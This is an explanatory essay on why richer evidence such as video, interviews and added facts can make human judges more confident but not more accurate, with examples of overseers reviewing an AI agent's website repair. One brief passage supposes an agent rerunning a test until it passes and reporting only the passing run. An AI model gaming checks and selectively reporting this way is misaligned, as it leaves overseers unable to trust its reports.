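# When Richer Evidence Makes Human Judges More Confident but Less Accurate

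## What a richer channel is, and how confidence is compared with accuracy

People often have to judge things they cannot check directly, such as whether a witness is telling the truth or whether an applicant will do well in a job. The evidence may be a written statement, a sound recording, a video or a face-to-face meeting. Researchers in psychology, law and management have studied for decades how the form of the evidence affects these judgments. A recurring worry is that seeing or hearing evidence raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. The same worry now applies to people checking the work of AI systems, which can include speech, recordings and demonstrations as well as text.

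Take an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps on its own, and suppose it has repaired a fault on a shop's website. The payment button did nothing when customers clicked it. The agent's written report names the faulty line of code and describes the change. A reviewer reads the report and puts the chance that the fix is sound at 70%. Then the reviewer plays a video that came with the report: the cursor moves to the button, clicks, and a confirmation page appears. Now the reviewer feels 90% sure. (Someone in this position, who checks an AI system's work or conduct and decides whether to accept it, is an overseer.)

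Whether the video justifies the 20-point rise in confidence depends on how often a bad fix would produce the same video. Suppose the button works on camera for 95% of sound fixes and 80% of unsound ones, because many bad repairs work for one card and fail for others. Out of 100 fixes like this one, 70 are sound and 30 are not, so about 66.5 sound fixes and 24 unsound ones would yield a video of a working button. Of those 90.5 fixes, 73% are sound, which justifies a rise of only three points. Confidence of 90% would be justified only if a working button were almost four times as likely with a sound fix as with an unsound one.

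Nobody knows those percentages for a single video, but over many fixes an employer could count how often the overseer was right when 90% sure. Most of the research is based on this kind of count.

### Channels, cues and media richness

A channel is the form in which evidence reaches a judge: text, sound, video, live presence or an interactive demonstration. One channel is richer than another if it carries more kinds of cue at once or allows quicker exchange. A cue is any observable feature that a judge may use, such as a test score, a tone of voice or a working button. A cue is diagnostic if it is more likely to appear when one answer is correct than when the other is, and the ratio of those two likelihoods determines how much weight it deserves. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes how experimenters apply the same idea to lying by coding true and false statements for behaviour that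 differs between them.

Evidence is vivid when it is concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the senses. This is separate from how diagnostic it is. The video of the button is vivid whether or not it is diagnostic, and a line in a test log can be highly diagnostic but very dull.

The best-known theory of richness comes from management research. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". They ranked face-to-face talk as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and numeric documents. A medium ranks higher if it gives immediate feedback, carries many cues, addresses a particular person and uses natural language. In their theory, rich media suit equivocal issues, such as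 whether to buy another company, where people do not yet agree on what the question is. Lean media are good enough for standard data and for questions everyone already understands, such as why clerical staff are leaving.

The definition covers any change in understanding, whether or not it is an improvement. That makes sense for Daft and Lengel's managers, who have to agree on how to interpret an ambiguous situation that no outside data will settle. But the overseer's question, whether the payment button works for customers, has a factual answer. Under the theory, such a question belongs mostly with lean media, such as reports and figures.

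At least one direct test also found little support for the theory. *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media* reports an experiment in which two-person teams made decisions over computer-mediated and video links. Participants noticed the differences in richness, and media with fewer cues slowed them down, but matching the richness of the medium to the equivocality of the task did not improve their decisions.

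### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct or, when people predict a quantity such as a student's grades, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Confidence is how likely judges say they are to be right, given as a probability or a rating. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy at each level of confidence, so about 80% of the judgments someone makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share correct.

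The invented figures below show an overseer who judges 100 fixes from written reports and another 100, equally hard, from reports with videos.

| Evidence | Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Report only | 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Report and video | 80% | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| Report and video | 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

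With reports alone, mean confidence and accuracy are both 68%, so overconfidence is zero, and calibration is perfect at both confidence levels. With videos, accuracy rises to 70% but mean confidence rises to 85%, which leaves 15 points of overconfidence. Confidence also becomes less useful for finding doubtful cases, because with videos accuracy is nearly the same at high and low confidence. With reports alone, the overseer was right much more often at 80% confidence than at 60%, so a manager could have sent the less certain cases for more testing.

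A judge can have zero overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel out underconfidence at others. A judge can also be well calibrated without knowing which fixes are sound. If half the fixes are sound, a judge who tosses a coin for each one and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the verdicts don't help anyone tell sound fixes from unsound ones.

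Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, also separate three meanings of "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The gap in the table does not involve comparison with others. Moore and Healy also report that people tend to overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, so the same judge can show a gap in either direction.

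### Discrimination and leaning

The share of correct judgments can also be misleading. If 90% of an agent's fixes are sound, an overseer who accepts every fix without reading it will be right 90% of the time. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, addresses this by separating a judge's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from any bias towards one answer.

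Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, which treats the strength of the judge's impression of each case as a single number. Here, the number is how suspicious a fix looks. For sound fixes, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For unsound fixes, the curve has the same spread but a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"), the measure of discrimination. The judge rejects a fix when its number exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. A criterion halfway between the means favours neither answer, while a higher one favours acceptance and a lower one favours rejection.

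Researchers estimate d' from two rates. The hit rate is the share of unsound fixes that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound fixes that the judge rejects by mistake. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. In Landy's worked example an observer scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 others, which gives 0.784 + 0.385, or about 1.17.

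A short step leads from d' back to the share correct. Put the criterion halfway, at d'/2. The judge is right about an unsound fix when its number lies above d'/2, which is half of d' below that group's mean, and this happens with probability Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The judge is right about a sound fix when its number lies below d'/2, and that probability is Φ(d'/2) as well. So with equal numbers of the two kinds of case and no leaning,

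share correct = Φ(d'/2).

A d' of 0.24 gives an accuracy of Φ(0.12), or about 55%, which is barely better than chance. A d' of 1 gives 69% and a d' of 2 gives 84%. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) inverts the formula to get d' from the best accuracy a judge could reach. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) gives the corresponding error rate, Φ(−d'/2).

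Leaning toward one answer lowers the share of correct judgments even when discrimination doesn't change. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a judge with a d' of 2 and a criterion half a standard deviation below the neutral point. That judge catches 93% of the signals but raises a false alarm on 31% of the other cases, so with equal numbers of each, the share correct is 81% instead of 84%. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in leaning, which needs a different remedy from a loss of discrimination. Lie detection shows a similar leaning called truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. In the studies pooled by *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), people correctly classified 61% of truths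 but only 47% of lies.

In Landy's account, a judge can reasonably feel sure when the impression lies far from the criterion and unsure when it lies close. A simple model adds a cut-off on each side of the criterion, beyond which the judge reports high confidence. A video could therefore make an overseer more confident in two ways. It might push the two bell curves apart, which improves discrimination, or it might only move the high-confidence cut-offs closer to the criterion.

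### Four results of adding a channel

The overseer who starts at 68% confidence and 68% accuracy now gets a richer channel. If their confidence rises, there are four possible outcomes for their accuracy. The figures are again invented.

| What happens | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise in step | 76% | 76% | 0 points |
| Confidence rises more than accuracy | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
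| Confidence rises, accuracy stays flat | 85% | 68% | 17 points |
| Confidence rises, accuracy falls | 85% | 62% | 23 points |

"More confident but less accurate" describes only the bottom row. Much of the evidence concerns the two rows above it, where people's accuracy improves less than they think or stays the same. These cases still cause harm if an overseer uses confidence to decide when to stop checking.

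Confidence and accuracy both need to be measured because one can rise without the other. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) showed 220 people online a jumble of objects for four seconds at a time and asked which type was the most numerous. One group saw each jumble twice, another five times and another eight times. Between two and five viewings, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 71.7% and confidence from 55.7% to 63.7%. At eight viewings, accuracy was 71.0%, no better than at five, but confidence had risen to 70.1%.

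This looks like the flat-accuracy row, but the last rise in confidence did not worsen calibration. Participants started out underconfident, and the extra viewings brought their confidence almost level with their accuracy. On a second question, they were badly overconfident. They gave ranges for the total number of objects that should have contained the true number 80% of the time, but after eight viewings the ranges contained it 36.8% of the time. Haran and colleagues varied the amount of evidence and kept the channel the same, so their results illustrate the measures but provide little evidence about video or speech.

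### Why free information should not hurt

The bottom row may seem odd, because a judge who gets a video on top of a report still has the report and could ignore the video. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for an ideal reasoner, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the theorem to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

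The proof takes a few lines. Let g(k, j) be the contribution to expected utility from act j in the cases where the observation comes out as k: for each possible state of the world, multiply the probability of that state together with result k by the utility of act j in that state, and add up. Someone who chooses without looking must pick one act for all results and gets

max over j of [ Σ over k of g(k, j) ].

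Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately and gets

Σ over k of [ max over j of g(k, j) ].

The second amount is at least as large as the first, because for each result, the best act given that result does at least as well as the single act that is best overall. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, and so never has to do worse than it would with one regime for the whole country.

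If each correct judgment has a utility of 1 and each wrong one 0, the theorem implies that adding a channel cannot lower an ideal overseer's expected accuracy. The overseer's average confidence changes by the same amount as its expected accuracy. In the payment button example, both start at 70%. Seeing the button work on camera raises the probability that the fix is sound to 73%. Seeing it fail lowers that probability to 37%, so the overseer switches to rejecting the fix, with 63% confidence. Weighted by the probability of each result, confidence and expected accuracy both average 72.5%.

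The probability that the fix is sound, averaged the same way, stays at exactly 70%. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms derives the general condition on learning that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. So if an overseer can predict, before watching the video, that it will leave them more convinced that the fix is sound, they are not treating it as evidence.

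The guarantee holds only on average, since good evidence can still mislead in a particular case. It also depends on assumptions that Skyrms spells out. Gathering the evidence must not change the thing being examined, as lighting your only match to check that it is dry would. The judge must also revise beliefs by the rules of probability, then choose the best act, and know all this in advance.

Some philosophers think the theorem fails even for good reasoners. Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock that narrows the hand's position to the true minute and the minute on either side. If the true minute is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa, so anyone betting on odd or even will favour the wrong answer every time. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler reports the traditional reply that purported exceptions hide a cost of learning. The clock is a real puzzle about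 inexact observation, but it depends on an observer who cannot tell exactly what they have observed and on a bet designed to exploit that.

In more ordinary cases, free evidence does harm only when the judge gives it the wrong weight or misreads how it was chosen. Suppose that accepting a sound fix gains 1 unit, accepting an unsound one loses 3, and rejecting either leaves the total unchanged. Accepting is then worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The ideal overseer is 73% confident after the video of the working button, so they reject the fix and neither gain nor lose. The overseer who feels 90% sure accepts, and over 100 such fixes gains 66.5 units on the sound ones and loses 72 on the unsound ones.

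An overseer could instead see the result of an automatic test, rather than a video, that 95% of sound fixes pass but only 20% of unsound ones do. If the agent uses the test honestly, the overseer earns 48.5 units per 100 fixes. But if the agent reruns the test until it passes and sends only the passing run, every fix comes with a passing result. An overseer who does not know this gives the test its usual weight, accepts all 100 fixes and loses 20 units.

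## Why more information can raise confidence and lower accuracy

People give free evidence the wrong weight even when it doesn't include video. In most experiments on this problem, judges receive more and more written facts about the same case. These experiments are a good place to start because a richer channel usually adds information along with voices and pictures, and extra information alone can raise confidence above accuracy.

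### Surer, but no more often right

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to investment researchers, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. Slovic gave them a list of 88 facts from the charts that bettors use, such as how much weight a horse would carry, how well its jockey had done in the past and how recently it had raced. The handicappers each picked the five facts they would want if limited to five, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40.

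The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter on intelligence analysis, describes the next stage of Slovic's experiment. He took 40 past races, removed anything that could identify them, and had the handicappers rank the top five horses in each. They ranked each race's horses four times, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 of the facts they had chosen, and each time gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%.

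Collins reports in *Additional information* that judges given five facts picked the winner 17% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have given 10%. Their confidence was 19%, which is close to perfect calibration. Accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with 40, but confidence rose to 24% and then to over 30%. Each accuracy figure rests on about 320 predictions, so the study could have missed a gain of two or three points, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the rise in confidence.

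That extra confidence could lose a handicapper money. Suppose a bookmaker pays out $4 for each $1 bet on a winning horse. A handicapper who thinks they will be right 30% of the time expects an average return of $1.20 per dollar and takes the bet. If they are right only 17% of the time, the average return is 68 cents.

Average accuracy stayed flat, but the eight handicappers differed. According to the part of Slovic's talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), three became less accurate as they got more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight grew more confident, so a rise in confidence did not show whose accuracy had improved. When Slovic had them judge races a second time, their rankings often changed, and they changed more when the handicappers had more information.

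The CIA chapter describes an earlier study, published by Stuart Oskamp in 1965, in which 32 psychologists with varying amounts of experience read the case file of a fairly normal person. The file came in four parts, each covering a later period of the person's life. After each part, the psychologists answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy barely improved.

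Even when extra information is of some use, it can raise confidence more than accuracy, as it did in three studies reported in Tsai, Klayman and Hastie's *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008). The psychologist Art Markman gives the figures for one of them in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners and point spreads of games between unnamed teams. They began with six measures of each team's performance that season, such as average yards gained, and received six more at a time until they had 30. With six measures, they picked the winner 63% of the time and were 68% confident. With 30, they were right 67% of the time and 79% confident. Overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

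### Why confidence keeps rising

Tsai and colleagues propose that people don't adjust their confidence for their limited ability to use additional information. A judge who has 30 numbers feels entitled to more confidence than one who has six, and that extra confidence would be justified if the judge could combine all 30 properly.

The formula share correct = Φ(d'/2) gives a rough idea of how much confidence that would justify. Suppose each football measure is equally useful and independent of the others, and the judge adds them up without error. The average difference between the two teams' totals then grows in proportion to the number of measures, while the random spread of the totals grows with the square root of that number. Since d' is the ratio of the difference to the spread, it also grows with the square root. Accuracy of 63% corresponds to a d'/2 of 0.33. Five times as many measures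 would multiply this by √5, to 0.74, which corresponds to 77% accuracy.

Perfect use of fresh information would thus have raised accuracy by 14 points. Participants' accuracy rose by 4 points and their confidence by 11, so their confidence grew almost as if they had fully used every new number. This is only an illustration, and Tsai and colleagues did not fit such a model. Football statistics also overlap a lot, because a team that gains many yards tends to score many points, so even a flawless judge would have fallen short of 77%.

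People also seem to have a poor idea of how much information they use. In one experiment that the CIA chapter recounts, stock market analysts predicted how much the prices of 50 securities would rise, then explained how much weight they had given to each factor, such as dividend yield or earnings growth. The researchers also estimated the weights statistically from the predictions. Researchers ran at least eight studies of this kind in various fields, and in all of them the statistical model described the experts' decisions better than the experts did. The experts thought they were weighing many factors, when a few largely determined their decisions. In 1964, R. N. Shepard guessed that people remember having attended to every factor at some point, and fail to notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

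If that is right, a judge can read 40 facts, use four, and still remember having taken account of 40. According to the CIA chapter, much of what analysts receive is either more detail about factors they have already considered or news about factors that hardly matter. Neither does much for accuracy, but both make the conclusion look better supported. Accuracy would improve if analysts had a more reliable value for one of the few important factors, or understood better which factors those are. Slovic's handicappers had chosen their five favourite facts first, so by their own ranking the other 35 were less useful.

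More facts also give a judge more to choose from. Markman suggests on The Health Care Blog that the football experts moved from particular statistics to general impressions, such as how good a team's passing attack was, and then noticed the numbers that fit the story they already had. Someone who favours the home team after six measures will probably find several more that support that choice among the next 24, whichever team is better.

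This last explanation also helps account for a result that doesn't fit the simple rule that more information raises confidence. *The illusion of information adequacy* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,261 people considered a hypothetical decision, some with all the relevant information and others with about half of it. Temple Law School's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes the decision as whether to merge or stay separate, with the half-information groups reading arguments for only one side. These groups were significantly more confident at first than people who had read both sides.

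Confidence seems to depend on both how many facts are available and how well they agree. An extra fact raises confidence if it fits the judge's current view or can be made to fit. A plain contradiction can lower it, as the CIA chapter acknowledges for intelligence analysts. The horse-racing and football studies gave judges long lists of loosely related numbers, which they could easily read selectively and which rarely contradicted their views outright.

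People can also feel better informed without changing their answers. In Oehler's study of a stock price forecasting competition, giving participants more information made them think they had more relevant information, but it didn't change their price estimates or their accuracy.

### How an interview can make predictions worse

None of these results shows average accuracy falling. At worst, the extra information was a waste of time that left people too sure of themselves. Clearer evidence of harm comes from research on unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like and may ask different applicants different things. (Structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone, predict job performance somewhat better.)

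A natural experiment in Texas shows how little such interviews can add. In 1979 the state legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school filled the places with applicants it had already rejected, largely because of their interviews. By the end of medical school and one year of postgraduate training, their dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, and honours did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had initially chosen.

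In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether the same person predicts less accurately with an interview than without one. They recruited 76 Carnegie Mellon University students as interviewers. Each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade point average for a particular semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier grade average, and the researchers told them that this was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Of the 76 interviewers, 68 also predicted a second student's grades from background information and earlier grades alone.

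Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with the actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one. If the interviewers had used only the earlier grade average as their prediction, the correlation would have been .65.

Dana and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is dilution, in which people give a good cue less weight when they also receive worthless information. Psychologists first demonstrated this in 1981, using interview snippets that participants themselves rated as uninformative. The other is sense-making, the ability to fit almost anything an interviewee says or does into a coherent story.

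An acquaintance of one of the researchers arrived 25 minutes late for a job interview because someone had told her the wrong time. Thinking she was five minutes early, she went straight in and got the job on the spot. Afterwards a member of the panel praised her composure at arriving so late. The panel had taken her calm as evidence of character and never asked a question that could have tested this. A less friendly panel might have read the same behaviour as arrogance.

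To test sense-making, Dana and colleagues had some interviewees answer at random. Interviewers in this condition could ask only questions with two possible answers. After a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly switched from truthful answers to a rule based on the first letters of each question's last two words. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. "Do you enjoy hard classes?" would get a yes because h and c are both in the first half, while "Do you study at night?" would get a no because a and n are in different halves. The rule also keeps the answers fairly balanced. If a share p of the final words begins with a letter from the first half, the chance of a yes is p² + (1 − p)², which is only 52% even when p is 60%.

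No interview broke down, even when the answers were random. Interviewers rated, on a four-point scale, how far they agreed that the interview had provided valuable information for predicting grades. The average rating was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after short honest answers to the same kind of question, and 3.12 after natural conversation, in which interviewers could ask anything and hear full answers. These differences were not statistically significant. Random answers did not make the predictions significantly worse either. Predictions correlated with actual grades at .42 after random answers, .20 after short honest answers and .29 after natural conversation.

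The experiment cannot show how much the interview raised confidence, because the interviewers rated how useful the interview was, not how likely their predictions were to be right, and they gave no such rating for the student they had not met. It does show a loss of accuracy together with an unjustified feeling of having learned something. The correlations are also based on only seven semesters of grades from five interviewees, so different grades in one or two semesters would have changed all the correlations.

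### The arithmetic of dilution

A small calculation shows how a worthless cue can do this much damage. Put earlier grades, the impression from the interview and actual grades on a common scale, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let earlier grades correlate ρ with actual grades, and suppose that the interview impression is pure noise, unrelated to either. A judge gives earlier grades a weight of w1 and the impression a weight of w2, so that

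prediction = w1 × earlier grades + w2 × impression.

Only the first term has any connection with the outcome, so the covariance between prediction and outcome is ρ·w1. Both terms add to the spread of the predictions, which have a standard deviation of √(w1² + w2²). Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives the correlation:

r = ρ·w1 / √(w1² + w2²).

With ρ = .65, as in the interview experiment, the correlation falls as follows.

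| Weight on the impression, relative to earlier grades | Correlation of prediction with outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | .65 |
| 0.5 | .58 |
| 1 | .46 |
| 1.84 | .31 |
| 3 | .21 |

A judge who gives the interview and the earlier grades equal weight loses almost a third of the correlation. The correlation would fall to .31 only if the judge gave the worthless impression almost twice the weight of the grades. Giving the impression a small weight does little harm, though, so an interview can seem a safe addition to someone who plans to use it only as a tiebreaker.

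The formula is an illustration that wasn't fitted to the data, and one of Dana and colleagues' results shows that it doesn't fit very well. If noise alone explained the drop to .31, predictions would have correlated only .48 with earlier grades. The correlations were between .53 and .67, so the interviewers relied on earlier grades more than the formula implies and still did badly. Perhaps some of their impressions moved predictions in the wrong direction for these particular students. The mismatch could also be chance, since there were only about 25 interviewers in each condition and few sets of grades.

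In the formula, the correlation depends on the ratio of the weights. A judge who gives earlier grades less weight, and puts nothing in their place, makes more cautious predictions that still rank the students just as well. The correlation falls only when something less predictive partly replaces the grades. This can be another cue, or it can be the judge's own inconsistency, like the shifting rankings of Slovic's handicappers, which adds random variation to the predictions in the same way. Inconsistency may be part of why 40 facts did not help the handicappers. They could have lost any benefit from the later facts by using all the facts less consistently.

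Dilution also lowers accuracy only when judges have a good cue to begin with. In a second experiment, Dana and colleagues had 64 students watch a video of an interview that someone else had conducted. Their predictions correlated .28 with actual grades, compared with .26 for students they had not seen interviewed, so the video neither hurt nor helped. But earlier grades were a much weaker guide for this set of interviewees, with a correlation of .37, and predictions without an interview had little accuracy to lose. Watching an interview may well be safer than conducting one, since viewers can't steer the questions towards what they already believe, but this comparison can't show that because the interviewees changed along with the method.

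The viewers made sense of random answers as readily as the interviewers had. In half the videos, the interviewee answered at random throughout, and viewers rated these interviews as informative as the honest ones. Dana and colleagues then told viewers that half the interviews in the pool were random and asked each viewer which kind they had seen. Of the 32 people who had watched a random interview, 13 identified it correctly, while 3 of the 32 who had watched an honest one wrongly called it random. These rates give a d' of about 1.1, so viewers could partly tell the two kinds apart, but they were strongly biased towards judging an interview honest. They were right 66% of the time, compared with the roughly 71% they would have achieved with the same discrimination and no bias.

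People don't expect any of this. In a third study, 169 students read a description of the first experiment and ranked the kinds of interview by how much they would help people predict accurately. In this version, the random answers lasted for the whole interview, but 57% of the students still preferred a random interview to none.

### When the extra information is not worthless

Interviewers who hear random answers are an extreme case. More troublingly, judges can also go wrong with information most people would want. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. All of them saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also learned which teams were playing. By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner could not expect to do worse after learning the names, and a fan might know about an injured player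 or a team that tends to finish strongly. But learning the names made participants less accurate, even though it made the fans among them more confident.

The participants who knew the team names relied less on the statistics, in part because they tended to back familiar teams even when the odds were against them. When Hall and colleagues let people bet real money, fans who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped them. Adding only the names raised their confidence and lowered their accuracy.

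Much of the evidence so far comes from students, but *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) reports two studies of people who were responsible for hiring decisions. Some predicted candidates' job performance from standardised test scores alone. Others also had information from an unstructured interview, and they were more overconfident. In a third study, a betting competition for undergraduates, the more overconfident participants won less. Scientific American reported that interviews made predictions less accurate as well as more overconfident. It also described Kausel's time working in retail, where hiring managers might ask one applicant about favourite celebrities and another about favourite colours.

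A reasonable defence of interviews is that they may occasionally reveal something that outweighs everything on paper, such as a trait that makes a candidate plainly unsuitable. If missing such a case would be very harmful, an interview could be worth having even if it makes ordinary predictions a little worse, and a correlation across all candidates would not show this benefit. Dana and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that interviewers can spot these cases without raising many false alarms, because they so easily find meaning in random answers. Their experiments didn't test this directly. The same defence applies to an overseer who tests an AI agent's repair, since one obvious failure could rightly override a persuasive report.

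### When confidence and accuracy rise together

More information doesn't always lead people astray. The largest body of evidence for this comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran to improve predictions of world events. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. IARPA chose questions it expected to be hard, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

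On average the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. In the first month, confidence was 59.0% and accuracy was 57.0%. In the last month of the third year, the figures were 76.4% and 76.1%. The questions had changed, so Moore and colleagues also followed individual questions as their closing dates approached. Confidence and accuracy rose together, with confidence slightly higher throughout.

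A much smaller study found that more information can reduce overconfidence. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked some participants for ranges that should contain the true quantity 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in such experiments. But with more information, people gave wider ranges and their predictions improved, so overconfidence fell. People with less information made more extreme estimates and seemed more certain of them, much like the people who had read only one side of the merger question. Perhaps additional facts reminded participants how many things could affect the answer, though it may also matter that they were giving ranges rather than picking a winner.

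The most important difference between these cases is probably how diagnostic the new information was. As a question nears its closing date, the news tends to settle it. Someone predicting whether an event will happen by the end of September knows more on September 20 than in June, if only because they know it hasn't happened by then. By contrast, the handicappers' later facts came from the same chart as their earlier ones, and the later football statistics were similar in kind to the earlier ones. The counting experiment by Haran and colleagues also fits this explanation, since extra views helped only up to a point.

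Forecasters in the tournament also had a reason to report their confidence honestly, because the organisers scored every forecast with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 and lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, and reports q, expects a penalty of

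p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25. Forecasters also had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which made it harder to think only about their favourite.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. The hour-long training taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average different opinions and to beware of overconfidence. It included a test with feedback on their calibration.

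| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people who worked alone, training cut overconfidence by about half, mostly by making them less confident. Working in teams improved accuracy. But people who had neither training nor a team were only 4.3 points overconfident, compared with 12 for the football experts with all their statistics, so training and teamwork can't be the main reason the tournament went so well.

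Scoring and regular feedback may have contributed, but every forecaster got both, so the tournament can't show how much. Forecasters were better calibrated at the end of each tournament year than at the start, which could reflect learning, but people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. The volunteers were also unusual in that a quarter of them had doctorates and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

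Even this group was overconfident at the top of the scale. People said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. The worst of the near-certain forecasts came soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. Forecasters' views of their own expertise on a question were also a poor guide to their accuracy.

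More direct evidence for feedback comes from research cited in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, in which extensive practice with clear, immediate feedback reduced overconfidence. The paper notes that life rarely provides such feedback. Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who do get it, since they find out the next day whether it rained. Intelligence analysts seldom do. According to the CIA chapter, even when an analyst learns that a predicted event has happened, it usually remains unclear whether it happened for the reasons the analyst gave. An overseer who approves an AI agent's repairs is closer to the analyst than to the forecaster unless someone checks a week later whether, for example, the payment button still works.

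## Whether vivid presentation makes claims more believable

A video adds facts to a written report and also makes the facts vivid. Many people assume that vividness is persuasive in itself. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the best-known case for this in their 1980 book *Human Inference*, arguing that vivid information influences people's conclusions more than dull information that is much stronger evidence.

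Nisbett and Ross give the example of someone buying a car. A consumer magazine has surveyed hundreds of owners and recommends a particular model. Then a guest at a party tells the buyer about a brother-in-law whose car of that model kept breaking down until he got rid of it. If 90 of 900 owners in the survey had serious trouble, adding the brother-in-law makes it 91 of 901, which raises the rate from 10.0% to 10.1%. Nisbett and Ross expected the story to change the buyer's opinion of the car far more than that.

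According to Smith and Shaffer's *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), Nisbett and Ross proposed that vivid information attracts attention, that people think about it more and go over it more often, and that it comes to mind more easily when they make a judgment. These mechanisms are plausible, but Myers notes in *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies* (2009) that the proposal rested largely on anecdotes and casual observation.

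Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness is also a problem because it depends partly on how people respond to the information. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness* (2022) points out that emotional interest and mental images are effects of a message, not features of it. If researchers call a message vivid only when it stirs people, finding that vivid messages stir people tells them little. Video usually counts as vivid by this standard. According to *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), people report stronger emotions after watching a video than after reading the same information, but this doesn't show that they believe the video more.

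### What the early experiments found

*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review of the experiments by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". By Myers's account, they found no consistent advantage for concrete wording over dull wording, or for video over speech or writing, and found that pictures did not make a text more persuasive. Only case histories, such as the story of a single patient, seemed to have more influence than drier information, and those results had other possible explanations. A case history usually differs from a table of statistics in content as well as vividness.

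Defenders of the vividness effect replied that the experiments were too weak to detect it. Smith and Shaffer report that many researchers had merely replaced print with an audiovisual version, and that most never checked whether people found the "vivid" message vivid. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as tests of Nisbett and Ross's theory, but comparing print with video is still the right way to find out whether the same message is more convincing on video. Weak experiments also can't explain why vivid messages sometimes persuaded people less than dull ones.

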